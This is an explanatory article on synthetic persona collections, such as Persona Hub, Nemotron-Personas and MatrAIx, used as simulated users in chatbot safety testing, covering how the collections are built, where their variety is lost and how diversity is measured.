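# Synthetic persona collections as test users for AI safety evaluation

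## What is a synthetic persona, and how does it stand in for a user in a safety test?

A synthetic persona is a profile of an invented person, written for a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to role-play. It can be a single sentence or many pages of biography. To test whether a chatbot is safe, developers and researchers have a language model play the persona and talk to the chatbot, instead of recruiting volunteers. This is quick and cheap, and nobody in a real crisis has to take part. However, the test covers only the users that a person or program has invented.

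Testers can take personas from a persona collection, a fixed set of stored profiles such as Tencent's Persona Hub. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a newer collection with profiles from 177 countries. Testers can also use a persona generator, a program that writes new personas on request. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator with three inputs: a setting (for example, "clients of food delivery apps in London"), the traits on which the personas should differ, and the number of personas wanted.

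A stored collection of personas lets two laboratories run the same test with the same invented people, but those people may not suit the product. Paglieri and colleagues tested an imaginary assistant that plans a move to London. Personas from Nemotron-Personas, a stored collection based on United States demographic statistics, raised noticeably fewer of the plan's problems than personas written for the test.

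### A test run, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant gives safe advice about sleep. Everything in this example is invented.

The tester draws a profile from a collection. It describes Tomasz, a 44-year-old lorry driver, recently divorced, who drinks whisky to fall asleep and makes jokes when he is embarrassed. A language model, called the simulated user, receives this profile and a situation in which Tomasz has an early shift and cannot sleep. It writes an opening message as Tomasz, and the company's assistant (the tested model) replies. The two take turns until each has written six messages, with Tomasz mentioning the whisky around the third message.

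The tested model receives only the messages, as it would with a customer. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, requires that the tested model receive its own character description and the dialogue so far, with no hint of which harm the testers are looking for.

Another language model, the judge model, then checks the transcript against a written rule. Here the rule might be that the conversation is unsafe if the assistant recommends a sedative after learning that the user drinks at night. The judge model returns 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. Some tests use more detailed labels. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), conversations run to twenty turns, and the judge model labels how serious a risk each user message discloses and whether each chatbot reply recognises that risk.

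The tester repeats all this with other profiles and averages the labels. If *y*ᵢ is the label of conversation *i* and there are *n* conversations, then

failure rate = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *n*

If 30 of 200 conversations are unsafe, the failure rate is 15%. That rate depends on both the assistant and these 200 personas. If the tester had drawn 200 teetotallers instead, the same assistant would have had no chance to break the rule, and its failure rate would have been 0%.

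### Why the user changes the verdict

An assistant that gives bomb-making instructions has failed no matter who asked, but whether advice is safe can depend on the user. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) define a "user-specific unsafe response" as one that fulfils a request and is safe for the general population but puts a particular group of users at risk.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked a chatbot how someone could lose weight without gyms or expensive diet plans. It gave sound, ordinary advice to eat a little less than the body burns, check weight once or twice a week, and measure the waist every two weeks. They then paired the answer with the profile of a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained her weight after anorexia. For her, counting and measuring are triggers for relapse. The answer advised people with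 a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only after all the instructions. A judge model that had not seen the profile scored the answer 5 out of 7, which counts as safe. In cases like this one, the score fell to 2 or 3 when the judge model had the profile.

No clinician checked those scores, and Kempermann and colleagues put more trust in the direction of the change than in its size. The change went in the same direction for real users with real illnesses. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied a version of the same scoring to health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About one in four of the conversations that looked low-risk in isolation became high-risk when the judge, again a language model, also saw what the user had disclosed in earlier chats.

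The chatbot in the weight-loss case knew nothing about the girl, so it seems harsh to call its answer a failure. How harsh depends on which models receive the profile, and tests differ on this. Kempermann and colleagues at first showed it only to the judge model. When they then added up to five personal facts to the question, the answers became safer for highly vulnerable users, though a gap remained. The test by In and colleagues gives the tested model the whole profile, so a failure can't be excused by missing information, and the judge model decides only whether the tested model refused. A conversation with a simulated user falls between these designs. The facts come out gradually, if at all, and the tested model can ask for them. This is closer to how people seek advice, but the result depends heavily on what the simulated user mentions.

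### The three personas of 2024

Early safety benchmarks had nothing like Tomasz. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes standard tests for AI, released a trial version of its safety benchmark in April 2024. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, define a persona as a "detailed, semi-fictional representation of a user". The three they wrote were not very detailed:

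- a typical adult, who does not set out to provoke unsafe answers but may ask about something that does;
- a malicious adult, who wants to harm others, knows little about how to do it, and has no tricks for getting round a chatbot's safeguards;
- an adult at risk of harming themselves, equally unsophisticated.

Each of the three personas was in effect a label on a prompt, with no age, job or history, and no model played it. Experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, such as "make a bomb", and sorted them by hazard and persona. Templates then turned the fragments into 43,090 prompts, each a single message with a single reply. About 86% of the prompts were assigned to the malicious adult and under 3% to the adult at risk, whose prompts dealt only with suicide and self-harm. All three personas used the same set of interaction types, so a suicidal person and a fraudster put their questions in much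 the same way. As in more recent tests, an automated judge, LlamaGuard, labelled every reply, and the share of unsafe replies determined the grade.

Vidgen and colleagues also left out prompts whose danger depends on who is asking. Their example is "What games do 15 year old boys like?", which is innocent from a parent buying a present but alarming from a predator. Leaving these prompts out was sensible for a test with one message and no profile, because nothing in the prompt shows who is asking. But it also excluded every case like the weight-loss advice. Vidgen and colleagues called the benchmark preliminary, said nobody should use it to assess real systems, and noted that few people are purely vulnerable or purely malicious.

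*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two personas in the full version, naive and knowledgeable. Either can be malicious or vulnerable, but only the knowledgeable one knows how to disguise a request, such as by claiming to be a safety researcher. The full version dropped the typical adult, added no finer personas, and still limited each conversation to one message and one reply.

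### Where variety can be lost

A long list of generated personas can offer far more variety than two or three labels, but it does not guarantee that a chatbot is tested with many different kinds of users, because variety can be lost at three points in the process of producing the failure rate.

**The profiles may be alike.** Language models are prone to mode collapse, a tendency to give a few typical outputs when many different ones are possible. Paglieri and colleagues report that asking a model for diverse personas usually produces people who cluster around stereotypical views, with few extreme or unusual combinations of traits. Asking for more personas does not obviously help, so a collection of a million profiles can still consist of variations on a few dozen people.

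**Simulated users may behave alike even when their profiles differ.** When Paglieri and colleagues put personas into a scene after a car crash, those made with the simpler methods stayed polite and cooperative even though a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. The model that plays a persona also affects how it behaves. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of how chat assistants serve different users, includes a terse persona with a list of needs. The persona mentioned fewer than one in ten of those needs when GPT-6 Luna played it, and about two thirds when GPT-5.6 Sol did. The tested model's score was lower with GPT-5.6 Sol, though this comparison comes from a run with only one tested model.

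If the simulated Tomasz never mentions the whisky, the judge model finds nothing wrong, and the conversation counts as a pass even though it tested nothing. Writing profiles carefully only partly solves this problem. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots and users with delusions, used 30 personas based on documented cases and reviewed by a clinically trained co-author. It still lists among its limitations that simulated users do not capture the cultural, linguistic and demographic variation of the people who turn to chatbots for support.

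**The tested model may respond alike to different users.** In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already disclosed the ulcer, the surgery or the suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT used these facts to adjust its tone and content, and then gave the advice without an added warning or a referral. Here the sameness belongs to the chatbot, and finding it is what the test is for. (Sometimes sameness is right: everyone who asks for a bomb recipe should get the same refusal.)

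If an assistant fails equally often with every persona in a collection of two hundred, it may be treating different people the same way, or the personas may be so similar that they all behave like one user. A tester cannot tell which from the failure rate alone, and has to compare the profiles and then read what the simulated users wrote.

### Density matching and support coverage

Even if no variety is lost, a tester has to decide which people a collection should contain, and in what proportions. Density matching makes each kind of person as common among the personas as in a real population. Support coverage makes every possible kind of person appear, however rare. ("Support" is the statistician's word for the set of all values that can occur at all.)

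Some invented numbers show the difference. Say that 1% of an assistant's users are recovering from an eating disorder, and that it gives unsafe advice to 60% of them and to 2% of everyone else. The failure rate across all users is each group's rate weighted by its share:

0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.6%

A tester who draws 100 personas at random from a density-matched collection will measure a failure rate near 2.6% on average, but will probably learn nothing about eating disorders. There is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 personas is in recovery, and if one is, a single conversation is weak evidence. In a collection built for coverage, 10 of the 100 personas might be in recovery. About six of those ten conversations will go wrong, which makes the problem easy to notice. But the overall failure rate is now about 7.8%, three times the rate for real users.

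A company needs the right proportions of users to estimate how many of its customers will get bad advice next month, but it needs the rare users to find out what can go wrong before release. Paglieri and colleagues call density matching "fundamentally unsuited" to stress tests, because rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the critical failures. That is a little strong, since a density-matched draw of 10,000 conversations would include about 100 people in recovery. But running enough conversations quickly gets more expensive as the combination of traits gets rarer.

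Support coverage is hard to measure because nobody can list every possible kind of person. Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge this and measure coverage only along traits fixed in advance. If those traits don't include medical history, a collection can span every combination of age, income and risk tolerance and still contain no persona with a history of anorexia.

They also point out that a tester who has full coverage can re-sample the personas afterwards to match any population. In the example, weighting the two groups by their real shares turns 7.8% back into 2.6%, but this is possible only because the 1% was given. There may be no such figure for a teenager in recovery from an eating disorder who has one close friend and no money of her own.

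## How are large persona collections made?

The way a persona collection is made affects whether it includes, for example, a teenager recovering from an eating disorder. Tencent's researchers had a language model guess who might read a given web page. NVIDIA's researchers drew ages, jobs and home towns from a statistical model of the census, and other groups started from fixed lists of attributes or real people's online posts. Each method makes some kinds of people easy to produce and others nearly impossible, and generating more profiles does little to change that.

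### Persona Hub: guessing people from web pages

Persona Hub began as a way to produce training data (Ge, Chan and colleagues, *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, 2024). Language models learn partly from text that other language models write, such as maths problems with solutions. Because of mode collapse, however, producing a billion different problems takes close to a billion different requests. Ge and colleagues, at Tencent's AI laboratory in Seattle, varied the requests by adding a different persona to each. For a removal van driver, the model wrote a problem about a truck with a 15-gallon tank and three deliveries, and for a chemical kinetics researcher, it wrote one about how fast a compound decays. This method works for almost any kind of text if there are enough personas.

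Ge and colleagues created personas with a method they call Text-to-Persona. They took pages from RedPajama v2, an open collection of web text, and asked a language model who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each page. In one of their examples, the model used a clinical guideline on giving injections to children to produce a paediatric nurse who gives the injections and looks after the children's safety and comfort. A list of mobile battle games led to a gaming enthusiast who wants to try other games in the genre.

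The instructions were to describe people as specifically as possible, so a machine learning researcher who works on neural network architectures was a better answer than "a computer scientist". Detailed pages also led to more specific personas. For example, a textbook passage on linear independence led to a mathematics enthusiast who is probably revising vector spaces and already knows how to solve the relevant equations.

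The guideline is entirely about children, but the persona generated from it was an adult nurse. Ge and colleagues note that Text-to-Persona is likely to miss people with little visibility on the web, such as a child, a beggar or a behind-the-scenes film worker. Their remedy, Persona-to-Persona, is to ask the model who has a close relationship with an existing persona. The nurse leads to a child with a chronic illness who regularly receives injections and relies on her for comfort, a colleague who prepares children for procedures through play, and the sales representative who keeps the clinic supplied. Similarly, a shelter worker leads to the beggar, and a film's lead actor leads to the crew member.

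Ge and colleagues repeated this step six times, with a nod to the theory that about six acquaintances link any two people. The numbers can grow very fast. If every persona led to three new ones, as the nurse does in the example, a single web page would yield

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093 personas.

The number three comes only from the paper's illustration, and the paper does not report how much of the final collection came from relationships. Still, the calculation gives an idea of how far a persona can be from any human-written text. A persona created in the sixth round is separated from the original web page by six earlier guesses.

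### Removing the duplicates

Billions of descriptions came out of these two steps, many of them nearly identical. Ge and colleagues removed duplicates in two passes.

The first pass compares words. For two descriptions, the similarity is

*J* = number of different words in both / number of different words in either.

Calculating *J* for every pair among billions of texts would take far too long. MinHash, a standard technique, gives each text a short signature (128 values here) from which a computer can estimate *J* quickly. Ge and colleagues set the threshold for a duplicate at 0.9.

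That removes fewer near-copies than one might expect. Take two invented descriptions, "a nurse who gives injections to children and keeps them calm" and the same sentence with "doctor" in place of "nurse". Each has 11 different words. They share 10, and 12 appear in at least one of them, so *J* = 10/12 ≈ 0.83 and both survive. In general, if two descriptions have *n* different words each and differ in a single one,

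*J* = (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1),

which stays below 0.9 until *n* reaches 19. For a persona of one short sentence, swapping one word is enough to get past this filter.

The second pass compares meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ge and colleagues discarded personas whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. This pass can catch paraphrases that share few words, and it may well catch some of the one-word variants. After they removed the remaining poor descriptions, 1,015,863,523 personas were left.

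The number of personas depends heavily on the threshold. Ge and colleagues suggest a stricter one, such as 0.5, for anyone who needs only a million personas but wants them to differ more. With that threshold, the same web pages would have produced a much smaller collection without losing any really distinct kind of person.

### What the billion does and does not mean

Ge and colleagues compare their total number of personas with 13% of the world's population. The comparison holds only for size, because no persona corresponds to a real person and the procedure doesn't use data on how many nurses, beggars or children there are.

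The profiles also contain very little detail, at one or two sentences each. The whole collection is something like 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly ten per persona. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions cover only major aspects of a person and leave out family background and life experience, and they hope later versions will be as detailed as a Wikipedia biography. At the current level of detail, Tomasz from the invented sleep test would be something like "a recently divorced lorry driver who has trouble sleeping". That description leaves out the whisky, which the test depended on entirely, so the model playing him would have to make up whether he drinks.

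Testers outside Tencent have worked with far fewer than a billion personas. The first release, in June 2024, contained 200,000, about one for every 5,000 in the full collection. Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024), the download page, warns that the data may contain inaccuracies, unsafe content or biases. In February 2025 Ge and colleagues added 370 million "expert personas with extraordinary expertise and skills", so experts make up more than 99.9% of the two releases combined. This suits the collection's original purpose, since personas of mathematicians led to harder maths problems than personas of ordinary people did. A safety test needs nearly the opposite, and a tester who draws at random from all the public personas will get almost only experts. Readers of a study that takes its users from "Persona Hub, a collection of one billion personas" may want to check which release it used.

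Ge and colleagues also considered simulated users, but as a source of training text. They asked a model to guess what a persona might request from a chatbot, and published 50,000 of these requests. They report that the guesses looked more like real requests when they first gave the model examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They also suggest letting a model continue the conversation from there, which is roughly what safety testers now do.

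### How Ge and colleagues checked the diversity

Ge and colleagues use the word "diverse" throughout their account of Persona Hub, but the measurement behind it concerns maths problems. They picked 100 pairs of personas with an embedding similarity of about 0.4, 100 pairs at 0.6 and 100 at 0.8. A model wrote one maths problem for each persona, with the randomness in its output switched off, and they compared the two problems in each pair.

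Similar personas tended to lead to similar problems, but the problems were less alike than the personas. When two personas had a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. The problems were more alike when the request specified finance and probability as the subject. Ge and colleagues conclude from this that Persona Hub can ensure diverse synthetic data "even at a billion scale".

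This is a small but reasonable check for training data. It does not show how varied the billion personas are, because Ge and colleagues chose the pairs for their similarity. The result would be the same whether pairs at 0.8 were rare or common in the collection. Varied maths problems also do not imply varied conversations. A golfer and a plumber can lead to different maths problems but might describe their insomnia to a chatbot in the same words.

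Persona Hub served its purpose well. Ge and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-7B, on 1.07 million math problems written with its personas. The trained model solved 64.9% of MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 49.6% for the instruction-trained version of the same size released by Qwen2-7B's maker. Two mathematics experts reviewed 200 of the harder synthetic problems and found only seven invalid. These results are not evidence about users, and Ge and colleagues do not present them as such.

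### Who gets in through web text

The procedure also determines which kinds of people are common. Leaving relationships and duplicates aside for a moment, suppose that the model reads *T* web pages and names one person for each. On average, the share of some kind of person *k* among the personas is then

share of *k* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_T) / *T*,

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model names a person of kind *k* for page *t*. The number of such people in the world appears nowhere in this formula. A kind of person becomes common if a lot of web text makes the model think of them as its author or audience. Professionals with guidelines to follow do well, as do hobbyists with forums. People who write little in public do badly even when others write about them at length, as with the children in the injection guideline.

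Removing duplicates shifts the proportions again, probably in favour of specialists. Ten thousand pages about football matches might all lead to "a football fan who follows the local team", and the filters would keep only one. Nearly all the personas from ten thousand research articles would survive, because they would be researchers with different topics. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in Persona Hub, but it follows from Ge and colleagues' findings that detailed texts give detailed personas and that the filters remove only close copies.

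Persona-to-Persona partly corrects this by adding the child and the beggar. But the child is added as the nurse's patient, with a description that consists of an illness, injections and reliance on the nurse. There is no professional through whom the method would add a healthy ten-year-old who is bored on a Sunday afternoon. The beggar is added through the shelter, so a homeless man who avoids shelters is harder to reach.

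This matters more for safety tests than for maths problems. When personas are generated through relationships, people at risk tend to be described as a carer would see them. A therapist persona, for example, could lead to a patient with anorexia who attends her sessions. A girl who has told nobody about her eating is a more worrying user for a chatbot, but hardly any persona in the chain could lead to her. A post she wrote on a public forum might lead to her, if the model generated a persona of the girl herself rather than of a school counsellor who reads such posts.

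### Nemotron-Personas: census first, description second

In Persona Hub a persona's age and job, if it has them, follow from a piece of text. NVIDIA, the chip maker, reversed the order for Nemotron-Personas, where a program first draws the facts about a person and a language model then writes the description. Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, describe four stages:

1. **Personality.** The program draws a score for each of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, with cut-offs at 20 and 80. Each score becomes one of five labels from "very low" to "very high", and each label becomes a short description, because a language model makes more of "exceptionally organized" than of the number 72.
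2. **Demographics.** A probabilistic graphical model, a statistical model of how attributes depend on one another, draws age, sex, education, marital status, occupation and place of residence. NVIDIA fitted it to census tables, administrative records and public surveys.
3. **Attributes.** A language model receives the results of the first two stages and makes up a cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies to match.
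4. **Descriptions.** A second call to a language model turns everything into nine texts. Eight are single sentences, on subjects such as work, money, health and food. The ninth is a paragraph about the whole person.

The second stage is needed because drawing each attribute separately produces nonsense, such as Meyer and Corneil's example of a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. Leaving the demographics to a language model tends to distort them. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), the data sheet for an extended version of the United States collection, a model alone typically produces ages in a bell curve, whereas the real distribution looks like a bulging pyramid.

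Even so, the statistical model can only reproduce dependencies for which it has data and room. NVIDIA gives the example of work and place. Once education, age and sex are known, the model treats a person's occupation as independent of their postcode:

P(occupation | postcode, education, age, sex) = P(occupation | education, age, sex)

A man of 50 who left school at 18 is therefore as likely to fish for a living in Nebraska as on the coast of Alaska. Users who want to check such things themselves may not find enough information in the documentation. Song and Hong (2026) note in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* that the card for the Korean collection doesn't name the statistical tables it is based on or give their dates.

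NVIDIA's description of the personas as grounded in real distributions is fair for the second stage, but most of what a safety tester cares about comes from the last two stages. The sentence about health should contain "very specific health conditions", which the language model chooses to suit the persona. In the stages that Meyer and Corneil describe, the model is given no statistics on how many people have diabetes, drink heavily or are recovering from anorexia. Official figures would supply the age, sex and occupation of a persona like Tomasz, but the language model would make up the detail about whisky. The 17-year-old girl in the weight-loss example cannot appear in the United States collection, because NVIDIA included only adults.

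When the program draws personality scores from a bell curve with these settings, only about 7% of personas score "very high" on any one trait. If it draws the traits independently, about one persona in 200 is both very high in neuroticism and very low in agreeableness, so a small random sample will usually miss this combination.

NVIDIA counts every description in a record as a separate persona, even though each record describes only one invented person. So the extended United States version has 9 million personas in 1 million records. Meyer and Corneil put the whole collection at about 53 million personas from seven countries. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas*, an index of the country versions, lists about 8.1 million records for those seven, and has since added El Salvador, Vietnam and Belgium.

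Like Persona Hub, the collection exists mainly to make training data. NVIDIA uses it to vary chat examples, logic puzzles and the sensitive requests used to train its Nemotron models to refuse. It also generates conversations for training models to use software tools, in which one language model plays a user with one of these personas and another plays the assistant. This is the same set-up as a test with a simulated user, except that the conversations are used to train the assistant.

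### MatrAIx: 1,290 attributes and a dependency graph

A schema is a fixed list of attributes with a fixed set of permitted values for each. In *MatrAIx*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) took the schema-based approach much further than NVIDIA did. Their collection, Persona 8B, has 8.3 billion records, about as many as there are people alive, and its schema has 1,290 attributes. Unlike Ge and colleagues, they built their collection to test AI systems and digital products with simulated users. A tester describes the intended audience, and the software retrieves matching personas.

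Most records are synthetic. The program fills in one attribute at a time, in an order set by a dependency graph, which is a network of arrows from each attribute to those that depend on it. Age bracket comes before education, for example, and primary language and region come before proficiency in English. The probability of a complete persona is the product of the probabilities of these single steps:

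P(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₂₉₀) = P(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × P(*x*₁₂₉₀ | parents of *x*₁₂₉₀),

where the "parents" of an attribute are the attributes with an arrow pointing to it.

For each step the program multiplies three numbers for every permitted value. The first is how common the value is in the population as a whole. The second raises or lowers that figure in view of the parents, and the third is 1 if the combination is possible and 0 if it is not. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the English proficiency of a persona from North America whose primary language is English. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

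| English proficiency | Share in population | Adjustment | Possible? | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.05 | 40 | 1 | 2.00 | 87.0% |
| Fluent | 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 8.7% |
| Intermediate | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Basic | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.7% |
| None | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The final column is each product divided by their sum, 2.30. "None" is ruled out because a persona cannot have English as its primary language and know no English. "Basic" is unusual but possible, so it stays. For a stress test, this method has an advantage over asking a language model for a typical North American, because unusual people come up at a known rate.

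The method is weakest in how it links attributes. Li and colleagues draw an arrow between two attributes only where a source directly reports how one depends on the other. The 1,290 attributes form more than 830,000 possible pairs, and no survey has looked at most of them. Where an arrow is missing, the program combines the two attributes largely at random, even if they go together in real life. The resulting persona may have a mix of habits, fears and skills that breaks no rule but would seem odd in a real person.

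The number of records is of little significance, because the program could have drawn as many as anyone wanted. Even if each of the 1,290 attributes had only two values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁰ possible personas, a 389-digit number, so 8.3 billion is a tiny sample. Li and colleagues treat two synthetic records as duplicates if they agree on 14 especially informative attributes. This rule ignores the other 1,276, so it can discard a persona that differs from another on almost all of them.

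The choice of attributes matters more for a safety test than the number of records. The schema used by Li and colleagues has 69 attributes for tools such as Excel and Python, and five for a person's emotional state and present intent. They call its organisation a design choice and publish the full list, so a tester can at least see in advance which attributes cover, for instance, loneliness or debt.

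The public release has 999,847 records, far fewer than the full set. Of these, 400,000 are synthetic, and Li and colleagues chose them so that the whole release roughly matches published figures for age, region, gender identity and urban or rural residence. They matched each attribute separately (the marginal distributions), so the release could have the right shares of people over 65 and of rural residents but still have too few rural residents over 65.

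### DeepPersona: a tree of attributes

A schema reflects what its authors thought to include. *DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used conversations to try to identify which attributes matter. DeepPersona is a persona generator, like the one by Paglieri and colleagues, rather than a stored collection.

Wang and colleagues gathered exchanges between users and chatbots and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, pick out the questions for which a good answer depends on who is asking. That left 62,224 question-answer pairs. The model extracted attributes from each pair and arranged them from general to specific, such as lifestyle, then food preference, then vegan. The researchers had already chosen 12 top-level categories by hand, including health and core values. After merging similar entries, they had a tree with 8,496 attributes.

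They describe their material as real conversations between users and ChatGPT, but this seems to be true of only part of it. Of the 64,000 dialogues and samples they list, 60,000 are "derived from Llama-3.2-3B-HiCUPID", which is the name of a language model. If those samples are synthetic, the tree mostly records the kinds of personal details that language models generate, and it may lack attributes that only a real person would bring up.

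The program first draws each profile's age, gender, occupation and location from tables. Wang and colleagues do not let the language model choose these, because models tend to default to the majority culture and to optimistic lives. The model then works out the person's values and attitude to life, invents one to three episodes from their past, and derives their hobbies from those episodes.

The remaining attributes come from the tree. The program sorts them by how similar their embeddings are to those of the core attributes, then draws from the nearest, middle and furthest thirds in a ratio of 5:3:2. A profile of 200 attributes therefore has about 100 near ones, 60 from the middle and 40 far ones. A nurse's profile will cover night shifts, but the far group may add her opinion of opera. The language model fills in each value based on the profile so far, which keeps the person consistent.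 However, this also means that the model's idea of a typical nurse can influence all the later answers, so the person may hold typical views even on unexpected subjects.

The profiles are fuller than Persona Hub's. Wang and colleagues used a judge model to count attributes, and it found an average of 51 in each profile, compared with four in a Persona Hub entry. A language model also scored the quality of a chatbot's personalised advice, which was highest with 200 to 250 attributes and declined at 300.

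Wang and colleagues also compared the personas with real people by having 100 personas for each of six countries answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, where 0 means that the answers have the same distribution. For the United States, the gap was 0.58 when the model was given little more than the country and 0.33 with DeepPersona profiles, which is a clear improvement but still a wide gap. A similar comparison on personality tests is hard to interpret because the published results appear to contain a copying error. The figures for Argentina and India are identical to three decimal places on all four measures, both for DeepPersona and for the simplest method.

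### Starting from real people

A human-grounded persona avoids some of this guesswork because it is based on material from a real person. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) used posts from the social network Bluesky, keeping only users with between 100 and 1,000 posts over two years. Fewer posts led to profiles that were very short or contained made-up details, and more would not fit into the language model's input. After non-English posts were also removed, about 170 million posts by 650,000 users remained.

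They took a random sample of about 3,000 of these users. They deleted names, links and contact details from each user's posts, then had Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small language model, use the posts to write a first-person life story. They also kept the record of who follows whom, so researchers can study the personas as a network as well as individually.

To check how well such life stories match the posts, Rahimzadeh and colleagues split the text of 250 personas into single claims and compared each with what the user had written. The posts supported 58% of the claims when there were fewer than 20 posts and 75% when there were more than 200. Even in the best case, the posts didn't confirm a quarter of the claims, which the model may have invented.

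The posts made the stories more coherent. A judge model found 0.22 contradictions per persona, compared with 0.96 in life stories a language model wrote without any real material and 0.05 in short personas written by people. The judge agreed with human readers only 69% of the time, so the exact values are uncertain. The posts had less effect on the personas' opinions. In one American opinion survey, Synthia personas gave answers somewhat closer to those of real respondents than the purely invented personas did. In another, the two groups were about equally far from real respondents.

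The largest human-grounded set is the other part of the MatrAIx release, with 599,847 records. Li and colleagues mapped material about real people onto their 1,290 attributes, leaving an attribute blank when the source did not support a value. They used a language model for free text and a fixed conversion table for coded survey answers. Six people rated 100 of the extracted profiles 4.1 out of 5 on average. Li and colleagues note that "human-grounded" describes a record's source and does not guarantee that every field is a verified fact.

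A collection based on real people can still lack variety. Of the 599,847 records, 323,438 come from Wikipedia biographies and 113,120 from a survey of software developers, so almost three quarters describe someone who is either notable or probably a programmer. Another 97,915 come from Amazon reviewers. The General Social Survey, which aims to represent American adults, supplies 63,532, or about one in ten. Another 355 come from volunteers who filled in a questionnaire for the project.

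Synthia is similarly selective, since everyone in it writes in English and posts often on a platform that attracted early adopters. In both cases, much as with Persona Hub, people are included only if they have written something or somebody has written about them. The exception is the survey data, for which researchers asked people who might otherwise never have written anything down.

### The five projects side by side

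| | Source of the people | Length of a profile | Attributes | Number released | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persona Hub** | Web pages, then relationships | One or two sentences | About 4 | 200,000, then 370 million experts | Training data |
| **Nemotron-Personas** | Census statistics, then a language model | Several single sentences; a paragraph in the extended version | About 20, plus the descriptions | About 8.1 million records in the first seven countries, counted as 53 million personas | Training data |
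| **MatrAIx** | Dependency graph; biographies, reviews and surveys | A list of values with short descriptions | Up to 1,290 | 999,847 | Testing AI systems and digital products |
| **DeepPersona** | Attribute tree, then a language model | A long narrative | About 200 | No fixed set; writes profiles on request | Personalised answers and social simulation |
| **Synthia** | Bluesky posts | A life story in the first person | No fixed list | About 3,000 in the evaluated set | Social science |

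## How is the diversity of a persona collection measured?

A persona collection can be diverse because it contains many kinds of people, because no kind dominates, or because the kinds are very unlike one another. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, call these variety, balance and disparity, terms from diversity research in fields such as ecology and economics. They tested 21 measures and found none that responded to only one of the three. Two measures can therefore rank the same collections in opposite orders without either being wrong.

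### Three types of people, two collections

Suppose that a population consists of three types of people, and that two invented collections represent it like this:

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Collection 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Collection 2 | 34% | 33% | 33% |

One way to compare them is the total variation distance from the population, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It is 0 for collection 1. For collection 2 it is

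½ × (|0.34 − 0.90| + |0.33 − 0.08| + |0.33 − 0.02|) = 0.56.

Another way is to ask how many types a collection has in effect, given that some are rare. If *p*ᵢ is the share of type *i*, then

effective number = exp(*H*), where *H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃).

*H* is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when the type of a randomly drawn persona is harder to guess. An effective number of 3 means that the collection is as varied as one with three equally common types. Collection 2 has an effective number of about 3.0, while collection 1 has about 1.5 because nearly all its personas are type A.

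So collection 1 is better on distance and collection 2 on effective number. A tester who draws 25 personas at random from collection 1 has a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of getting none of type C, compared with less than one in 20,000 for collection 2. Which collection is better therefore depends on the purpose, since collection 1 suits density matching and collection 2 suits support coverage.

### Distance from a reference population

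For any number of types, with shares *p* in the population and *q* in the collection, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ × (|*q*₁ − *p*₁| + |*q*₂ − *p*₂| + …).

Song and Hong point out that the share of any group formed by combining types is off by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.02, the share of women over 70 in Seoul, for example, is wrong by at most two percentage points.

A difference of two percentage points can mean that a rare group is missing entirely. Suppose a third collection has 92% type A, 8% type B and nobody of type C. Its distance from the population is only 0.02. Random draws of 25 personas from collection 1, which matches the population exactly, have an average distance of about 0.06 just by chance. Song and Hong therefore also report the largest error in any single category and compare the distance with what random sampling would produce.

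The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence reacts much more strongly to a missing type:

KL = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*q*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*q*₂) + …

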